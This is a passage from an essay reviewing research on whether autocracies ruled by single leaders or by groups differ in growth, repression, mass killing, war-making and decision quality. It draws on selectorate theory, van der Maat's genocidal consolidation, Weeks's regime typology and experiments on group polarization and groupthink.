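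That insurance is far from complete, because in the data of Blattman and colleagues, growth varies much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Having a party or council does not by itself produce steady growth. The chance of rapid growth that a country gives up may also be worth less than it seems. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2024), in *Have autocrats governed for the long term?*, find that autocracy is a gamble for growth rates but not for wider measures of development. They think the rapid growth of some autocracies probably came from the regime's self-interest rather than from unusually benevolent leaders.

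Growth statistics probably also understate the value of avoiding disasters. Mao's Great Leap Forward, his attempt to industrialize China in a few years, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but a study of this kind counts it only as a short run of poor growth in one country.

### Repression

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, find that repression increases as a leader concentrates power. They measure personal rule by degrees, so they can track changes within a regime as well as compare strongmen with committees. The result makes sense, because a leader who has sidelined his colleagues has fewer people who could object to arrests and torture.

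Two things could make this relationship look stronger than it is. First, a leader facing serious unrest may crack down and take emergency powers in the same months, in which case the unrest would be causing both. Second, if the relationship was measured with the Geddes score, part of it would come from how the score is defined, since one of the eight indicators is whether the leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial. But that is only one indicator, and it concerns officers, whereas most victims of repression are civilians.

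The kind of repression also depends on which organization is in charge. Alemán studied 121 countries between 1946 and 2010, using experts' ratings of censorship, the suppression of independent groups, torture, political killing and freedom to travel abroad. He analysed all five together because a government that relies heavily on one may have less need of another. Communist regimes censored more than other autocracies, suppressed independent groups more and restricted travel far more, but did not torture or kill significantly more. Regimes that depended on military force tortured and killed more. On a scale of about six points, communist rule reduced freedom to travel by roughly 2.1 points, compared with about 0.5 for full military control.

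Alemán's explanation is that communist parties have members in workplaces and neighbourhoods, so they hear about opposition early and can often prevent it. Soldiers who have just seized power lack these connections, so they try to frighten people they cannot watch. He contrasts Cuba with Chile. Cuba's revolutionaries shot about 600 people without due process after taking power in 1959 and later imprisoned many others, but unlike Chile's secret police, they did not make opponents disappear.

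Some of Alemán's checks weaken his conclusion. When he looked only at changes within countries, the arrival of communist rule also went with significantly more political killing, though less than the arrival of military rule. That model's estimate for military rule is larger than the whole rating scale, so its figures are hard to take literally. His main results also did not hold in another human rights data set, which begins in 1981. And the regimes that carried out the deadliest communist campaigns, those of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot in Cambodia, were highly personalistic by Alemán's own description.

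These results do not compare juntas with single rulers. Alemán's military measure is based on how far soldiers put the chief executive in office and could remove him, so a regime can score highly whether a council of commanders governs together or one general dominates the others. By this measure soldiers had some influence in 82 percent of his observations of autocracies, whereas Geddes and colleagues class only about 13 percent as military regimes, the type in which senior officers can limit the leader. The communist category also covers both kinds of rule, since it includes Stalin and the committee that succeeded him.

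Fidel Castro dominated Cuba at least as thoroughly as Pinochet dominated Chile, so the number of rulers cannot explain why Castro's regime relied mainly on prisons while Pinochet's relied on disappearances as well. Argentina's junta, whose three commanders could veto one another, used disappearances more than either regime.

### When leaders kill to defeat their rivals

In April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists among the country's Hutu leaders then organized the killing of more than half a million members of the Tutsi minority in about three months. They also fought other Hutu leaders. For three days the army, under reformist officers, exchanged gunfire and artillery fire with the extremists' Presidential Guard in and around the capital. Within two weeks the genocide had spread to all the territory the government held, and the extremists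 had removed the reformist commanders and regional governors.

Mass killings and purges have coincided in other countries too, and van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, thinks this needs explaining because each is dangerous for a leader. Killing people because of their ethnicity, religion or class shows them that obedience will not save them, so more of them fight back, and it may bring a foreign invasion. A purge may provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. A leader who only wanted to destroy a hated group would be expected to deal with his rivals first and start the mass killing once he was safe.

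Van der Maat argues that some leaders use mass killing to defeat their rivals, a strategy he calls genocidal consolidation. It begins when a leader faces colleagues who are roughly as strong as he is and have followers in the army, police and local government. If he attacks them directly, those followers will probably unite to defend them. So he arms militias, often made up of poor young men, that his rivals do not control, and lets these militias take property and status from a group outside the regime.

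Once the killing starts, local officials and officers have to help, stand aside or resist. Resisting exposes them as enemies, and the leader can then kill or replace them. Standing aside is much safer, and it still helps the leader enough, because a rival whose followers stay neutral cannot fight back. The killers also work in public and force bystanders to join in, which makes their support look wider than it is. Eventually the rivals have too few followers to protect them, and the leader purges them.

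In Rwanda, resistance to the killing was strongest in districts where the reformists were dominant, and some officials there organized local people to stop it. As the extremists won neighbouring districts, militias moved in from there. Most of the officials then gave in or resigned, and the militias killed or drove out nearly all the rest.

To test the theory, van der Maat listed every campaign between 1950 and 2004 in which a government outside the established democracies killed at least 10,000 civilians a year. Nineteen took place where guerrillas were strong and were meant to deprive them of food and recruits. The theory does not apply to these. The other twelve took place in areas the government securely controlled. Ten leaders or factions began them, including Suharto in Indonesia, Idi Amin in Uganda, Pol Pot, and Mao, who began three. These twelve campaigns killed at least eight million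 people, about twice as many as died in battle in all wars between states since 1945.

Six of the twelve campaigns followed a year with a coup, an attempted coup or reports of a plot. The data include 292 such years, so a campaign followed about 2 percent of them. The other six campaigns followed about 0.3 percent of the 2,272 years without any such event. A campaign was roughly eight times more likely after a year with signs of conflict within the regime. After allowing for wealth, population, guerrilla war and the type of regime, van der Maat still finds a clear link with such conflict for these twelve campaigns, but not for the nineteen against guerrillas.

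The pattern is even stronger for purges. Van der Maat counted only the removal of people who could have threatened the leader, such as army chiefs, heads of the secret police and governors with troops. Leaders purged such rivals in 22 of the 44 years when these campaigns were under way (50 percent), compared with 13 percent of other years and 11 percent of years of mass killing against guerrillas. The same leaders purged powerful rivals in only 3 of their 87 other years in office, so they did not do so routinely.

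The campaigns also seem to have made their leaders safer. Van der Maat compared each of the ten with up to fifty leaders who were about as likely to start a campaign but did not. Over the next five years, those who killed were significantly less likely to die violently or go to prison. They were also less likely to lose power to insiders, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Pol Pot and the Rwandan extremists did lose power, but to invading or rebel armies, after defeating their rivals at home.

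### Rivalry or ideology

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino and others attribute most such campaigns to leaders' beliefs. On this view, a communist or an ethnic supremacist kills a group because it has no place in the society he wants to build. Van der Maat accepts that ideology helps leaders choose victims and recruit killers, but he argues that it leaves too much unexplained. Pol Pot's policy of seizing rice, for example, fell hardest on the Northwest, a region run by a rival faction, and nothing in communism required him to single it out. Ideology also cannot easily explain why leaders would start these campaigns when they were least secure. And if they were fanatics who did not care about their own safety, they should have fallen more often than other leaders, but they fell less often.

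The point about timing is weaker than it appears, because a leader may see his rivals as part of the group he hates. Mao apparently believed in 1966 that Liu Shaoqi, his second-in-command, was leading China back to capitalism. If so, attacking Liu and attacking "class enemies" were part of the same project, and ideology had helped to create the rivalry. Scott Straus sees the Rwandan genocide as a desperate attempt to avoid losing a civil war. Van der Maat replies that much of the killing happened far from the rebels, where the government could have singled out the rebels' actual supporters.

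Mao's Great Leap Forward, one of the twelve cases, fits the theory poorly. No other Chinese leader matched Mao's power in 1958, and most of the victims died of hunger. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticized the policy in 1959, after the famine had begun, and Mao purged him for it. This appears in the data as a purge during mass killing, as the theory predicts, but it looks more like Mao punishing Peng for pointing out his mistake.

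The measure of rivalry also has problems. It includes alleged plots, which a leader planning a purge has good reason to invent. Van der Maat points out that most of the six campaigns without a recorded coup or plot also followed serious infighting, but a historian who looked for infighting would find some in most autocracies. With only twelve cases, reclassifying two or three would change the results considerably.

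Findings also depend on how mass killing is defined. In *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, Wayman and Tago (2010) compared two standard data sets, one covering "democide", a broad term for governments killing civilians, and the other covering genocide and the mass killing of political groups. Regime type generally helped predict when democide began, but had no significant effect in the second data set.

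Even with these weaknesses, van der Maat's study is the strongest evidence that a divided ruling group can be more dangerous than a secure ruler. When its members have reason to fear one another, they may kill people outside the group to defeat their rivals within it. A member who wins this way gains far more power, so the danger may be greatest while group rule is breaking down into one-man rule.

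Most divided regimes still avoid this danger. No such campaign followed in 286 of the 292 years with signs of rivalry. Stalin's successors fought over power for years while reducing the terror. Part of the reason may be that losing was no longer fatal after Beria's execution. Molotov's punishment, for example, was to become ambassador to Mongolia. Van der Maat expects genocidal consolidation only where leaders who lose power are likely to die or go to prison. Leaders who can lose safely have much less reason to do something so extreme.

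### Starting wars

The political scientist Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), sorts autocracies by whether insiders can punish the leader for a foolish war and whether the regime is civilian or military. This gives four types:

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can reliably punish him |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein |
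| Military | Junta, such as Argentina from 1976 to 1983 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin |

The leader of a machine has to worry about party officials who would also suffer from a defeat and have no particular attachment to military solutions. The leader of a junta answers to fellow officers, whose training and careers make them readier to see force as necessary and effective. Bosses and strongmen answer to nobody. Weeks adds that men who fight their way to sole power tend to be unusually ambitious and comfortable with violence.

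Weeks finds that machines are no more likely than democracies to start military disputes with other countries, while the other three types are more likely to. Most of these disputes are threats, shows of force or border clashes that never become wars. In a later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she argues that bosses and strongmen lose more of the wars they fight, yet are less likely to lose office as a result.

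Group rule seems to make aggression much less likely among civilian regimes. The difference is smaller among military regimes, because the people who could stop the leader often share his views on using force. There is still some evidence of a difference, since military strongmen start more international wars than military governments whose officers can restrain their leader. Strongmen may have more to fear from losing office, because they so often face exile, prison or death afterwards, and a war can look like a way to stay in power.

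Brian Lai and Dan Slater disagree with Weeks about which of the two distinctions matters. Their 2006 study, which used the same four labels, found that military regimes started more disputes than party-based ones, and that whether one man or a group ruled made little difference. They argued that generals without a strong party have trouble keeping control at home and look for support through conflict abroad. If they are right, a junta is about as likely to start a dispute as a single general, and a dictator with a strong party is about as likely to start one as a politburo. The two studies classify many regimes differently, so part of their disagreement is about measurement, a problem throughout this research.

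Personal rulers may also blunder into wars because they get bad advice. Frantz and Ezrow argue that a ruler who can choose all his advisers will pick people too weak to overthrow him, who also tend to be less competent. Because they depend on him for everything, they avoid telling him things he does not want to hear. Advisers in party and military regimes have usually worked their way up and know more. But well-informed colleagues can still persuade one another of something false, as Soviet leaders did when they decided to invade Afghanistan.

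Frantz and Ezrow suggest that military regimes have another advantage in a crisis. If a general makes a threat and then backs down, his colleagues may remove him, so foreign governments should take his threats seriously and be more willing to give way. If they don't give way, the same pressure can keep him from backing down. In April 1982 Britain sent its fleet to the Falklands even though Galtieri could hardly have withdrawn without losing the support of his fellow officers.

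### The number of rulers, the checks on them and their origins

These studies compare regimes with and without a party, officer corps or legislature that can restrain the leader, but none counts how many people rule. Such bodies usually also bring more people into decisions. Regimes like Mexico's and small ruling groups with no outside check could help separate the effect of restraint from the effect of the number of rulers, but both are rare, and the standard data sets often classify the same regime differently.

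Regimes also differ in how they began. Frantz and Ezrow, following earlier work by Geddes, argue that after a group seizes power, a disciplined party or army can stop its leader from taking personal control, but a loose band of followers cannot. Parties that survived a long revolutionary war are often disciplined. But a party able to restrain its leader may also be better at collecting taxes, running schools and keeping order, so countries under such parties might do better even if sharing decisions at the top made no difference.

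Comparing each country with its own past, as Blattman and colleagues do, controls for differences between countries that never change, such as geography. It does not control for a third factor that could strengthen or weaken a party and change the economy in the same years. Causation can also run the other way, since a war or an economic collapse may persuade frightened members of a ruling group to accept a strongman.

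The leaders' deaths that Jones and Olken studied come closest to an experiment because their timing is random. Usually, however, such a death replaces one leader with another rather than with a group. Stalin's death was a rare exception. The group that succeeded him released many prisoners from the camps, but a committee whose members had never feared their own police might not have done so.

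## How many rulers there are and how many supporters they need

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, argues that a government's policies depend mainly on how many supporters it needs to stay in power. This influential theory implies that the number of rulers matters less, so a dictator and a junta that both depend on the same few hundred officers should govern in much the same way.

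The theory divides a country's people into nested groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a recognized say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. Each letter also stands for the size of its group.

### Private rewards and public goods

In selectorate theory, leaders want to stay in office and keep as much of the government's revenue as they can. They can reward supporters with private goods, such as monopolies and chances to take bribes, which go only to the winning coalition. Or they can provide public goods, such as national defence and fair courts, which benefit everyone.

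Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. The leader can divide it equally among the coalition's members or spend it all on a public good worth 2 to every person in the country. Each member would get 100/W from the private split, so members prefer it when

100/W > 2, or W < 50

Suppose a coalition can either split 100 among its members or have a public good worth 2 to each person in the country. In a coalition of 9, each member would get about 11.1 from the split and so would prefer it. Members of a coalition of 5,000 would get only 0.02 each, and all of them would prefer the public good. The coalition of 9 would still choose the split in a country of a million people, where the public good would be worth 2 million in total. Its members need not be greedier than the 5,000, because each gains more from the split when fewer people share it.

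In the full model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), leaders usually provide both public and private goods, and the share of public goods rises as the coalition grows.

### Why supporters stay loyal

A leader with a small coalition seldom has to hand over the whole budget, because its members fear losing their places. A challenger can promise to reward his helpers, but once in power he can replace them with people he prefers. In the model, each helper's chance of keeping a place is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, the group from which its members are drawn. A larger selectorate gives the new leader more people to choose from, so changing sides is riskier.

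A simplified version of the model shows how much this fear is worth to the leader. Suppose there are 9 supporters, and each values all future years together at nine times the present one. The challenger offers to split the whole budget this year, which gives each supporter 11.1. After that he would pay the usual yearly reward, v, to 9 people of his choice. The current leader's supporters stay loyal if

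v + 9v ≥ 11.1 + 9v × W/S

| Size of selectorate | Chance of keeping a place under the challenger | Yearly reward per supporter | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 percent | 11.1 | 0 |
| 18 | 50 percent | 2.0 | 82 |
| 900 | 1 percent | 1.1 | 90 |

With a selectorate of 900, the supporters get less than the 2 that the public good would have given them, and the leader keeps almost all the money. With a coalition of 5,000, the leader provides the public good. Supporters would enjoy it whoever was in power, so they lose nothing by changing sides, and in this simplified version the leader must spend the entire budget to keep them.

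Members of a medium-sized coalition can be worse off than members of a smaller or larger one. If 40 of the 900 belonged to the coalition, each would get only about 0.26 a year. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that such members may support either a purge that spares them or a move towards democracy, since both could leave them better off. It also finds that leaders tend to shrink their coalitions when the main danger is a coup and expand them when it is a popular revolt.

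Supporters also accept smaller rewards the longer a leader stays in office, according to *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023). In the paper's model, a new leader does not yet know which supporters to trust and gradually replaces those who prove unsuitable. Suppose half are unsuitable at first and the leader identifies a fifth of the remaining unsuitable ones each year. A supporter's yearly risk of dismissal then falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent after ten years. Those who remain have more to lose from a change of leader, so they accept less. The paper also finds that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in office, though the size of the coalition matters more. Mexico's six-year presidencies may therefore have helped ordinary people a little, even though each president dominated the government.

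### One ruler or five

Suppose five people take over from a single ruler but need the same nine officers. The officers still prefer the private split, and the five share what one ruler used to keep. Even counting the five, the coalition has only 14 members, far below the 50 at which the public good becomes the better offer. Replacing the officers with loyal AI systems would shrink the coalition in either case.

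Having five rulers would make a difference if each brought a separate group of supporters whom the others also had to satisfy. If each ruler had 20 supporters, the coalition would have 100 members, enough to make the public good more attractive. Sharing power among several rulers can therefore help the public indirectly, but only if it increases the number of people the government has to please.

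Selectorate theory predicts that juntas will differ from one-party dictatorships because their selectorate, the group with a say in who rules, is smaller. In a junta only officers have a say, while a ruling party may have millions of members. A junta's supporters are therefore harder to replace, less loyal and more expensive. Military regimes tend to be the shortest-lived autocracies, which fits the theory, but this may also be because officers have the weapons to carry out a coup.

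Rule by one person does not, on average, rest on narrower support than military rule. For *Behind the Throne* (2025), Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 country experts on which social groups had kept each regime in power since 1789 and how large these groups were. They converted the answers on size into a scale on which higher scores mean broader support. Democracies average 1.4 and autocracies −0.6. Personalist regimes average 0.0 and military regimes −0.3. Among autocracies, those run by a ruling party have the broadest support, with an average of 0.9.

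Gamal Abdel Nasser, who dominated Egypt from 1954 until he died in 1970, had an unusually broad coalition. His government gave land to peasants, made university free and promised graduates state jobs. Egypt scored about 1.3 in this period, close to the average for democracies. Afghanistan's communist regime, which Soviet troops protected in the 1980s, scored about −1.1. It had a politburo and rival factions, and its leader for most of the decade, Babrak Karmal, never dominated it the way Nasser dominated Egypt. Argentina's junta shared power even more equally, but it also relied mainly on a small group, the officer corps.

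The experts' scale measures W only indirectly, because it counts whole social groups and its lowest category covers anything up to about 1 percent of the population. In a country of 26 million, such as Argentina in 1976, that category could cover 9 generals or 260,000 people.

### Measuring the coalition

The original tests used a much cruder measure, which did not count supporters. A country got one point if its government was not military and up to three more for open and competitive politics. This gave W five possible values, while S had three. Because military governments could not get the first point, juntas were automatically scored as having smaller coalitions, and the measure could not test whether they did.

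This score had a correlation of about 0.8 with a measure of democracy, which made the two hard to separate. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the original method made W look far more important than it was. Before comparing the two, that method removed from the democracy score everything that W and S could predict, so any effect W and democracy shared was attributed to W. This gave the same estimates for W as leaving democracy out altogether.

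Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions had been associated with higher government spending but were now associated with lower spending. The book had also reported that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived almost 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too large.

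Clarke and Stone also found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S. The data therefore could not show whether supporters' fear of exclusion had an effect separate from that of coalition size, although the two play different roles in the theory.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, accepted the statistical criticism. Their *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) presented new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy, and argued that W still predicted both public goods and private benefits. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, replaced the old score with one built from V-Dem's ratings of political institutions. Across 30 measures of government policy, the new score generally predicted policy better than eight standard measures of regime type, including among non-democracies.

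The result for non-democracies is the most relevant for comparing a dictator with a junta, since the earlier results could come mostly from differences between democracies and autocracies. But it still relies on institutions to estimate the coalition's size, and Knutsen and his colleagues find that institutions explain only part of the variation in autocracies' support. In *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, Bormann and Hug propose using the population shares of the ethnic groups represented in power instead. This gives a numerical estimate, but a ruler may give a group a few posts without needing the support of most of its members.

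### Who the supporters are

Even a perfect count of a ruler's supporters would not show what they want. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical scores for the size of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) for most of the period they studied. Yet China and Vietnam began to grow quickly, while North Korea stayed poor. South Korea and Taiwan also grew faster than the Philippines from 1950 to 1970, although their W scores implied that they would grow more slowly.

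Gallagher and Hanson argue that China's policies changed because different people entered the coalition. Deng Xiaoping brought in more provincial officials who stood to gain from economic reform, without making the Central Committee much larger. Selectorate theory cannot explain this change because it assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things.

Another objection is that, in the original model, people outside the selectorate could threaten a ruler only by working less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolutions to the model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Rulers with oil or foreign aid can respond to unrest by restricting freedoms, while those who need their citizens' work have more reason to offer concessions. Gallagher and Hanson reply that the model still treats schools and free speech as parts of a single public good. China provided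 more schooling while suppressing free speech. When laid-off workers protested there in the late 1990s, officials often paid them their back wages and jailed the organizers.

A few fast-growing countries in one region cannot refute a claim about averages, and South Korea and Taiwan faced hostile neighbours that gave their rulers unusual reasons to develop the economy. But these cases show that a small coalition does not force a government to neglect the public. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a later article by Gallagher and Hanson, adds that the selectorate is hard even to define where no formal rules govern how leaders are replaced, and concludes that the theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding autocracies.

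Venice is another difficult case because its Great Council more than doubled in size as it closed to new families, yet commoners then lost much of their overseas trade. The galley trade benefited a whole class of nobles but nobody outside it, so it was neither a private reward for a few people nor a public good. Five thousand supporters might likewise prefer a privilege reserved for them to something that benefits everyone.

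### Supporters or vetoes

Selectorate theory mainly predicts who benefits from a government's policies. The view that colleagues' vetoes matter mainly predicts how far a government can change course and whether one member can take over. The two disagree most clearly when the number of people with vetoes changes but the supporters stay the same, or the reverse:

| Change | Selectorate theory expects | The veto view expects |
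|---|---|---|
| One member overrides the others but needs the same supporters | Little change in who benefits | Larger and more sudden changes in policy |
| A single ruler needs many more supporters | More public goods | Little protection against rash decisions |

Argentina and Chile come close to the first comparison, since both military governments relied heavily on their officers. Argentina's armed services blocked the sale of state companies, while in Chile, where Pinochet controlled the executive, the government sold hundreds. Vetoes explain this difference better than coalition size does. But Chile kept its largest copper company in state hands, and a tenth of that company's export earnings went to the armed forces, the kind of private reward that selectorate theory predicts.

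China offers a comparison within one country. Between 2012 and 2022 the Central Committee stayed about the same size, but Xi Jinping's colleagues lost their ability to block him. The abrupt end of the zero-Covid policy is consistent with the view that policy can change more suddenly when fewer people can veto it. But Xi also replaced many officials and may now need the support of fewer of them, so the effect of losing vetoes is hard to isolate.

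Nasser's millions of supporters in Egypt gave him a reason to build schools, and many Egyptians gained from his policies, as selectorate theory would predict. But his supporters had no means of stopping a dangerous decision in time. In May 1967 he closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and in June Egypt lost the Sinai Peninsula in a six-day war.

Adding supporters may even weaken the people who could stop a leader, as Kaire argues about Mexico. After reforms in 1977 and 1983 strengthened opposition parties and local authorities, presidents sidelined union and oil-industry leaders they had once needed. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, Robert Mugabe gave his party and army more power in return for help against his opponents, and they eventually removed him.

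Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions of supporters last longer, including among autocracies. For an otherwise average regime, the estimated yearly risk of collapse is about 10 percent with one supporting group and less than 4 percent with ten or more. A larger coalition reduces the risk of popular uprisings, but not of military coups or of leaders overturning their own regimes. A ruling group that wins over more of the public may therefore be safer from revolt without its members being any safer from one another.

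## What experiments show about groups taking risky decisions

Selectorate theory deals with what rulers want, but rulers also make mistakes. The commanders who invaded the Falklands misjudged how Britain would respond. A common argument for committees is that several people's errors partly cancel out. Research on students, gamblers and company bosses supports this in some settings. In other experiments, groups repeated their members' errors or even enlarged them.

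### When errors cancel out

Suppose several rulers each estimate how many troops an enemy will send, and the group acts on the average of their estimates. Let v be the variance of one person's error, a measure of how widely his estimates scatter. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For n members,

variance of the group's error = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

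Squaring the sum of the errors produces n terms that average v, one for each member, and n(n − 1) terms that average rv, because each member pairs with every other. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula.

With five members and unrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.20v, and the typical error is 55 percent smaller than one person's. If r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68v, and the typical error is 18 percent smaller. Adding more members of the same kind hardly helps, since a group of twenty would reach 0.62v and no group, however large, could get below 0.60v. Two people with unrelated errors would reach 0.50v. A politburo whose members rose through the same party and read the same police reports therefore gains little from its size.

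The formula also leaves out any bias that all the members share. If each member tends to underestimate the enemy by the same amount, b, so does their average, and its expected squared error is b² plus the variance above. When b² is as large as v, the average of five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 has an expected squared error only 16 percent lower than one person's.

Many decisions are a choice between yes and no, so a group can't settle them by averaging its members' opinions. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, describes a model by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which a project goes ahead only if several people approve it. Larger groups then reject more bad projects, but also more good ones. Suppose that three generals judge plans independently, and each would approve 80 percent of good plans and 30 percent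 of bad ones. If all three must agree, they approve only about 3 percent of the bad plans, but also only about 51 percent of the good ones. This trade-off is worthwhile when a bad plan could start a war, but not when the country urgently needs to change something.

### Students, gamblers and chief executives

The economist Alan Blinder came to think committees were slow while he was vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this in two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students. Every student played both alone and with the other four, so the experiments compared the same people in both settings.

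In one experiment, students drew coloured balls from a computerized urn that started half red and half blue. At some point the mix changed to 70 percent of one colour. The students had to say which colour, and they lost a point for each draw they waited after the change. In the other experiment, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and tried to keep unemployment near 5 percent and inflation near 2 percent after a hidden shock.

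| Result | Alone | In a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: average score out of 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Urn: wrong colour | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Economy: average score out of 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Economy: standard deviation of scores | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Economy: first move in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |

Groups did not wait for significantly more information before acting, though they probably took more time. Their average scores were only about 3.5 percent higher, but the spread of scores in the economy game fell by more than half. Since scores could not go above 100 and most were already high, much of this drop probably came from avoiding very bad games. For a country, avoiding very bad decisions may matter more than slightly improving the average.

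Requiring groups to be unanimous instead of deciding by majority made almost no difference. In the economy game, they averaged 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity. Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along at once, so students rarely used their right to block a decision.

Groups also seem to be more moderate outside the laboratory. Every year people in Alaska bet on when the ice on the Tanana River will break up. *Moderation in Groups* (Adams and Ferreira, 2010) studied 290,051 guesses from 2002, when the jackpot was $304,000. The standard deviation of the guesses was 6.84 days for people betting alone and 5.94 days for betting pools. Individuals were also nearly twice as likely as pools to bet on a date earlier than any on record.

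Part of this difference may arise because people with odd opinions prefer to bet alone. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because people who bet both alone and in pools also made their more extreme guesses alone. The pools' more moderate guesses were not noticeably more accurate, since about 6 percent of both pool and individual guesses named the right day.

Chief executives are more like rulers, because they hold power over other people for years. Adams and colleagues studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was its only executive on the board, or also held the other top titles. They compared the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives to the fifth with the least powerful. After adjusting for the stock market's movements, the companies' average monthly returns had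 a standard deviation of 1.4 percent in the first group and 0.7 percent in the second. The companies with powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers.

Founders often run young companies in volatile industries, but their companies' returns were still more variable after Adams and colleagues allowed for company age, size and industry. Power had mixed effects on average performance. These results resemble Jones and Olken's findings on autocrats who died in office, since in both cases concentrated power made it matter more who held it.

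### Risky shift and polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave people imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer could keep a safe job or join a new company that might fail. Each person chose the lowest chance of success at which he would advise taking the risk, and then a group discussed the case and agreed on an answer. Groups tended to accept worse odds than their members had on average beforehand, which Stoner called the risky shift.

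In later experiments, groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, such as whether a couple who often quarrelled should marry. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students about Charles de Gaulle, whom the students rather liked, and Americans, whom they rather disliked. After discussion, the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. Psychologists call both of these shifts group polarization, meaning that discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned.

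EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, gives two common explanations. When a group leans one way, most of the arguments its members hear support that side, and some will be new to them. Members also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit what the group seems to favour.

Polarization is compatible with the results from Alaska and Princeton, because a discussion can bring a group's members closer together while moving them all in the same direction. The students with the urn also had a task with a right answer, so someone who reasoned well could show the others why. The engineer's dilemma has no right answer, and members had little to go on except one another's arguments and attitudes. Decisions about war often involve both kinds of question. A general can check how many aircraft the enemy has, but will find it much harder to know whether its government will fight.

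*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct three habits of thought that can make war more likely. People tend to think less of a peace proposal when an enemy makes it, and to assume that an enemy who harmed them did so on purpose. When they expect a loss, they also often choose a gamble that might make things worse over a smaller, certain loss.

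In three large experiments, groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Neither putting one member in charge nor letting everyone decide as equals helped much, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. The averaging argument predicts this for a bias that nearly everyone shares. Choosing members with different backgrounds reduces r, but it doesn't reduce b if people of every background have the same bias.

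In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer applied these findings to Ukraine. He thought Vladimir Putin might take bigger military risks because the invasion was going worse than Putin had expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this tendency. The experiments support only part of his argument, because they show that discussion leaves these biases in place but did not test whether colleagues with a veto would use it.

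### Groupthink

In April 1961 the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy and his experienced advisers had approved a plan with obvious weaknesses. The psychologist Irving Janis concluded that the group's high morale contributed to this decision. According to the Institute for American Values (2015), he found that advisers kept their doubts to themselves, especially once Kennedy had shown enthusiasm, and that each took the others' silence for agreement.

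Janis called this groupthink, a desire for agreement so strong that members stop examining alternatives. He expected it in close-knit groups that were under stress, cut off from outside opinion and led by someone who made his preference clear. His other cases included the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy stayed away from some meetings and had his advisers argue over several options. This comparison is useful because many of the same people took part in both Cuban decisions. But Janis knew how each case had ended when he chose it, which makes it easy to find faults in the discussions that preceded the failures.

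Later tests supported Janis's claims about leadership better than those about closeness among group members. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist M. L. Flowers, teams whose leader announced a preferred solution early proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no clear difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had readers of historical accounts rate how the groups in Janis's cases had behaved. The ratings largely agreed with Janis about which groups had suffered from groupthink, but groupthink was associated with poor procedures and biased leadership, not with closeness or stress. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, using records released since Janis wrote, argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than any wish for harmony.

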